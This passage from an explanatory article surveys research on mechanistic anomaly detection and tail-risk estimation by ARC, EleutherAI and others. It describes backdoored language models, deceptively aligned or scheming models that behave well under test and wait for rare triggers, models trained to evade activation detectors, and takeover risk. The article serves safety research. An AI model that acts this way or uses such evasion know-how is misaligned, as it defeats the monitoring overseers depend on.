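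Jenner also gave reasons against the work. There was no agreed definition of a mechanistic anomaly, so the benchmarks would rest on intuition. Any benchmark with a known ground truth might be a poor proxy for realistic cases, and researchers might never find out. He hoped to reduce this risk by using many different benchmarks and making some artificially hard. He also acknowledged that other safeguards might be enough in the short term, and that ARC's theory might be the better approach in the long term.

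Finally, specialised methods might beat general ones. Supervisors may have examples of failed tampering or a few known anomalies, and would want to use them. Redwood's results on the stories had already suggested that specialised methods could do better. Jenner replied that general methods would still be useful as baselines.

### Removing the names

EleutherAI then made its quirky test harder by using 16 names to prompt Alice's behaviour and 16 to prompt Bob's. The trusted data included only four of the Alice-like names, and the test data included the other twelve. Scores fell on several datasets, which suggests that the original detector had partly relied on the names.

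The group also tried detectors that came closer to measuring why a model gave its answer, using attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if one altered the activity of a particular component. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of these methods consistently beat detectors that used only activations.

There were exceptions, such as questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, on which EleutherAI found that an attribution detector scored 0.93 and a standard activation detector 0.57. Averaged over all the datasets, however, the best detector that processed inputs one at a time used activations and scored 0.87. Another activation detector reached 0.94 by using the whole unlabelled test batch at once. That helps if the same anomaly occurs many times, but not if people have to stop its first occurrence.

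In April 2025, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose) compared detectors by average AUROC on two models, Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The detectors included Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor and the quantum entropy score. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the trusted average, allowing for normal variation. The local outlier factor measures how isolated an input is compared with its nearest neighbours. The quantum entropy score detects directions in which the test batch varies more than the trusted data.

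| What the detector reads | How it scores an input | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, whole batch | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Performance varied widely between tasks, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. On Llama, the detectors averaged 0.93 for addition but 0.49 for questions about the populations of cities, which is no better than chance. Some of the failures occurred because Llama never properly learned Bob's rule on three of the non-arithmetic datasets, which left little for a detector to find. But Llama did learn to behave differently as Bob on the population questions and on questions about the tone of reviews, and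 the detectors still did badly on both.

Johnston and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, as Jenner had suggested, and found no improvement over plain activations on Llama. Detectors based on activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets, whatever scoring rule they used, and generally did well where Alice's and Bob's activations were already easy to separate. Such detectors can show that the model's internal state is different but not whether the difference affects the answer, so they fall well short of tracing the model's reasons. Attribution detectors, which were meant to fill that gap, picked up somewhat different signals, but combining them with activations brought no gain.

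Johnston and colleagues thought that such methods might work as weak detectors for low-stakes uses. For high-stakes uses, they called for better detectors and better tests, because they could learn little from their artificial tasks about how a detector would perform on a real one.

By May 2025, Jenner had joined Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, and his forum profile listed no post on anomaly detection after April 2024. EleutherAI continued part of his programme and credited him with ideas, code and the quantum entropy method.

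### Asking which weights two answers share

A newer detector, from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), comes closer to ARC's original question of whether the trusted set can explain an output. It makes a thousand or more small random changes to a model's weights. After each change, it measures how well the model still predicts the answers in the trusted set and the answer it originally gave to the new input. If the two measurements rise and fall together, the answers probably depend on the same mechanism. If they vary independently, the detector flags the new input.

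The theoretical argument is that a hidden mechanism must not disturb normal behaviour, or people would notice it in ordinary testing. It should therefore depend mostly on combinations of weights that hardly affect normal answers. Real mechanisms overlap somewhat, so the separation is not exact.

Keenan and colleagues tested the new detector on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with several backdoors. In the hardest of the ordinary cases, the model gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography showed they were a software engineer. The new detector reached an AUROC of 0.98, while the best of four activation detectors reached 0.76. With a simpler trigger in Llama 3.1 8B, it scored about 0.99. The activation detectors did worse on a model trained to evade them, but the new detector still separated every case. The researchers did not train a model to evade the new detector.

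The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on a quirky arithmetic model. This was a fairly easy test, because the questions were no harder than the trusted ones and the prompts used the original two names. The 2023 detector had already scored close to 100% on arithmetic when generalising from easy questions to hard ones. Keenan and colleagues did not test the method on the language tasks where EleutherAI's detectors had failed.

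They did test what happens when the trusted set contains the behaviour that people want to catch, which Matolcsi had raised as a problem for detecting schemers. On an image classifier with a backdoor, the AUROC of the basic version fell only from 0.984 to 0.979 when 1% of the trusted images contained the trigger, and to 0.931 at 5%. A small amount of contamination does not necessarily ruin a detector, at least when the anomaly is a single planted mechanism.

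The main drawback is that the method is slow, taking about 26 seconds per output on Llama 3.1 8B with one high-end processor. At that rate, checking a million outputs one after another would take about 300 days. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster activation detector first and using their method to confirm what it flags. If the first detector flagged 10,000 outputs, the second check would take about three days. But the second check can only remove false alarms, so any bad output that the first detector misses will still get through.

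## ARC's change of immediate goal, 2024–2026

In 2022 ARC wanted explanations of how a network works mainly to detect anomalies. By 2024 it also wanted them to estimate the probability of rare failures, which it hoped would keep AI systems well behaved on unfamiliar inputs. An overview of its research that year presented this use alongside anomaly detection, its preferred route to ELK. Both uses needed explanations, so ARC could look for them without first deciding which use mattered more.

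### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) imagines an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm. Call the assistant M and the distribution of requests it receives D. A separate program C, the catastrophe detector, reads each suggestion and outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The task is to estimate

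P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D,

when this probability is so low that billions of trials might not produce a single failure.

Once M, C and D are fixed, the answer is a definite number, and anyone can say how far off an estimate is. Neither ELK nor anomaly detection has such a target. In ELK, "the diamond is safe" is an informal idea that somebody would have to locate inside the model. But some of the vagueness has moved into C, which has to capture what people mean by a catastrophe. ARC admitted it did not know how to build a detector that would catch most catastrophes and still let a useful assistant pass. It also assumed that C would take too much computation to run on every output, since otherwise people could use it as a filter.

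Even a rough estimate of an assistant's failure rate could be useful. A deceptively aligned assistant might recognise almost every test and behave well in it, but it would probably misjudge the situation very rarely. A harmless assistant is far less likely to cause a catastrophe by accident, because catastrophes take complicated, deliberate action. The two would therefore have very different failure rates, even if testers never saw either one fail.

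ARC applied the same reasoning to the diamond in the vault. Even a skilled tamperer might be caught once in a trillion attempts. If people could estimate the tiny probability of detected tampering and train the system to reduce it, they might get a vault that protects its sensors without training on examples of sophisticated tampering. Tampering would have to be detectable at least occasionally, but people would not need to determine whether the diamond appeared on camera for the usual reason.

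Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, doubted that a schemer would misbehave often enough on random inputs for an estimate to detect it. It could wait for a signal such as the correct factors of a 2,048-bit number that nobody knows how to factor. The chance of a random input containing that signal is too small for any practical estimate to register, yet somebody might one day find the factors. Hilton said the risk of small estimates getting "lost in the noise" was one of the objections he took most seriously.

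ARC's first experiments were also discouraging. By 2024 its methods had not beaten importance sampling, which draws inputs that are more likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for this bias. They did beat ordinary random sampling, according to Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*. The team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the new goal as outperforming random sampling at understanding what networks output. ARC wanted to do this with mechanistic estimates, which predict a model's behaviour by analysing its computation instead of running it on many samples.

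Suppose that the catastrophe detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, that each holds with probability one in a million, and that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Someone who treated the system as a black box would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see one catastrophe. If they knew its structure, they could instead estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them, using about a million samples for each, or three million in total.

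The estimate holds only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A model aiming to cause a catastrophe could make them occur together, so an explanation has to reveal any common cause. ARC researcher Mike Winer later described mechanistic analysis as breaking a frightening object into pieces that "can't conspire against you".

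The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimation can always be made to work at least as well as sampling. If one runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets a mechanistic estimator achieve an error no larger than this with about the same amount of computation, whatever N is.

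As stated, the principle allows an explanation that simply contains the answer. ARC therefore requires the estimator to do well on average over randomly chosen questions about the network. There are too many possible questions for a short explanation to contain all the answers.

"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition, but ARC's working rule is never to assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. For example, suppose a simple argument gives a network's average output as 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs checked, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would count only the 100 checked cases and give 100/2ⁿ. If the output is always 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator should not give the right answer until it has that explanation.

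This strictness seems to put the estimator at a disadvantage. For instance, a circuit with a 100-bit input might output 1 on 49% of inputs when a simple argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the discrepancy. ARC replies that such a gap must have a cause. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Given an explanation of which bits are irrelevant, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer.

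Knowing only that explanations exist would be of little practical use, so ARC has a stronger version of the principle, in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network is being trained, using at most a comparable amount of computation. If that works, safety would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC calls a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

### What ARC could show for random networks

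The clearest result so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and normally distributed inputs. In an MLP, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They used ARC's cumulant propagation method from 2022, which can also track higher-order correlations between units.

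Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their method reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and fairly high accuracy. In experiments on networks 256 units wide with the more common ReLU activation, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate versions started to do worse than sampling, although the theory implies that they would outperform it again on wider networks.

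The advantage was largest for rare events. Wu and colleagues gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would need. That many samples would miss an output with a probability of around one in 570,000 about 99% of the time, but the method's typical error for such outputs was under 30%. It remained better than every alternative they tried until the probability approached one in 57 million.

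Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggested that this was because the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random. ARC had already encountered this problem in networks with one trained layer, where the high-order correlations that the method discards may be the important ones. Very deep networks, narrow networks and real-world inputs also remain open problems.

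ARC has since opened the problem to outsiders. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) invites entries for networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, with a deadline of 17 October 2026. The contest should improve the estimates, but these networks still have no learned behaviour to explain.

### Where anomaly detection stands in the 2026 plan

Winer described the current plan in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, stressing that he spoke only for himself. Researchers would monitor a model throughout training to detect structure as it forms, and turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator. They would then use the estimator to predict how often the model would cause a catastrophe on realistic inputs, and train the model until the predicted rate was acceptably low.

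The plan has four required ingredients: estimators for many kinds of network, ways to identify structure, a treatment of real data, and a mathematical function that scores outcomes as good or bad. Winer listed mechanistic anomaly detection as a fifth ingredient and marked it "optional".

He thought that a working anomaly detector would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what people wanted. But he could not explain at all how one would work, and had the impression that nobody else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic, but the work was "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tried to understand why models perform well.

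Only the first of the required ingredients has substantial results. Winer wrote that, on identifying structure, ARC did not have a single non-trivial problem it fully understood, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC had spent very little time on real data, and he considered the choice of what to align models to the most neglected part.

That last ingredient, the scoring function, brings back the problem anomaly detection was supposed to solve, because it has to reward a model for making the world better, not for making people believe that it is better. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano suggested using the estimator to predict how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. The estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model could do so in a way that no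 investigation would uncover.

Christiano answered that people will eventually have to refer to the causes of what they observe, for example by defining the diamond as whatever produces the normal pattern of sensor readings. The 2022 plan was based on this idea. He still had reasons to think it should work, but called it far from a complete story. ARC has therefore postponed the problem, and on its website it still presents the current work as the most promising approach to the agenda in its ELK report.

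### Facts that have no explanation inside the model

Matolcsi had a more basic objection to any plan that relies on explanations. A language model that reads "Barack" will predict "Obama". The full explanation involves an election and the history behind it, none of which is in the network, so one has to accept the pattern as a brute fact about the training data. But if "the model behaves well when we ask it to" can also count as a brute fact, the explanation will leave out what people wanted to find. Matolcsi did not see how ARC could decide which patterns to accept as brute facts and which to explain.

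Requiring deeper explanations would not solve this. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. A search rewarded for better explanations might use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the part of the model that plans a betrayal. In 2025 Hilton conceded that ARC could not avoid the problem in any realistic application, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

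Christiano replied in 2026, after his return to ARC, and agreed that the earlier position had been worrying. ARC had been prepared to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns, and it was then unclear why a model's honesty should not be accepted in the same way. ARC now holds that everything purely computational should have an explanation. For example, it should be possible to calculate how much less likely a chess program is to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing games with the same amount of computation. Only facts about the outside world would come from data.

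On this view, one looks for the simplest set of facts about the data from which the model's behaviour follows, without having to separate facts that need explaining from facts that do not. "Obama follows Barack" is simple to state, but "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it would be a poor choice of basic fact when a simpler set would do.

Christiano thought the new answer was bolder and more falsifiable, but not necessarily more comforting. ARC would have no excuse if it failed to explain a network whose task was purely computational. But it still has to decide which facts about the data are worth learning, and Christiano acknowledged that this part had received less attention. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

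The new position depends on treating data and model differently. Winer argued that training has optimised the model to look good to people, perhaps to the point of fooling them, while nothing has optimised nature in that way. Samples are therefore enough to learn about the data, but understanding the model requires examining its internals. A mathematician who assessed the programme in 2026, after applying unsuccessfully to work with ARC, objected that the data is less and less free of such optimisation, because people paste model output into their questions and AI agents read what other models have written. The mathematician considered the work on random networks solid but saw no route from it to a guarantee for a leading AI system within a few years, and pointed out that better estimators could also make training more efficient.

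Winer mentioned deliberately poisoned data in a footnote and tentatively expected filtering to deal with it. Ordinary model-written text seems a smaller threat to his argument, because sampling will still show how common it is. The threat is greater if a model can influence which inputs appear in the sample and save the dangerous ones for later.

### Christiano's odds

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and planned to spend his first six months mainly on its research. He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and called ARC's approach the most promising backup plan if they do.

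In *Returning to ARC*, he described the plan as two bets. The first, which he considered very likely, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that if gradient descent can produce a complicated network, it can also produce an account of how the network works. The history of mathematics gave him some hope for the second bet, but he put it at less than even odds.

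He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. These goals, which do not include anomaly detection, are to find explanations of trained models automatically, to extend the method to real data, and to answer questions about behaviour that sampling cannot answer. He thought ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the overall risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. Matolcsi had reported in 2025 that ARC's researchers usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance, so the estimate had not risen after a year of faster progress.

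Christiano saw a significant chance that, if the approach fails, ARC will know within 6–12 months, or during 2027. One early test is AlgZoo, a collection of very small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. Christiano told a commenter that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks and that doing so would be "a huge milestone". In late September 2026, the newest post on the Alignment Research Center blog was Winer's overview from June.

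### The 2022 premise in late 2026

Christiano's original case for experiments on anomaly detection relied on existing models being too weak to provide hard instances of ELK. That premise looks less plausible now. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that AI systems already recognise that they are being evaluated, and that as AI speeds up research, people may struggle to understand its solutions in unfamiliar fields quickly enough to trust them. People who cannot tell whether such a solution is correct have a good reason to want the model to report what it knows.

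The idea that such solutions could supply hard instances of ELK is an inference, not a claim by ARC. The model might be mistaken and so have no hidden knowledge to report. Even if a solution is hard to check, training might not favour a human simulator over a direct translator. Christiano wrote that people expect oversight to fail once humans cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out, and that nobody knows when this will happen.

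Still, researchers could now run an experiment that would have been hard in 2022. They could train a model to report errors in proofs that people can check, ask it about proofs that people can't check, and score its answers whenever a computer-checkable formal proof later shows whether they were right. They could test an anomaly detector the same way, using correct proofs that people have checked as its trusted set.
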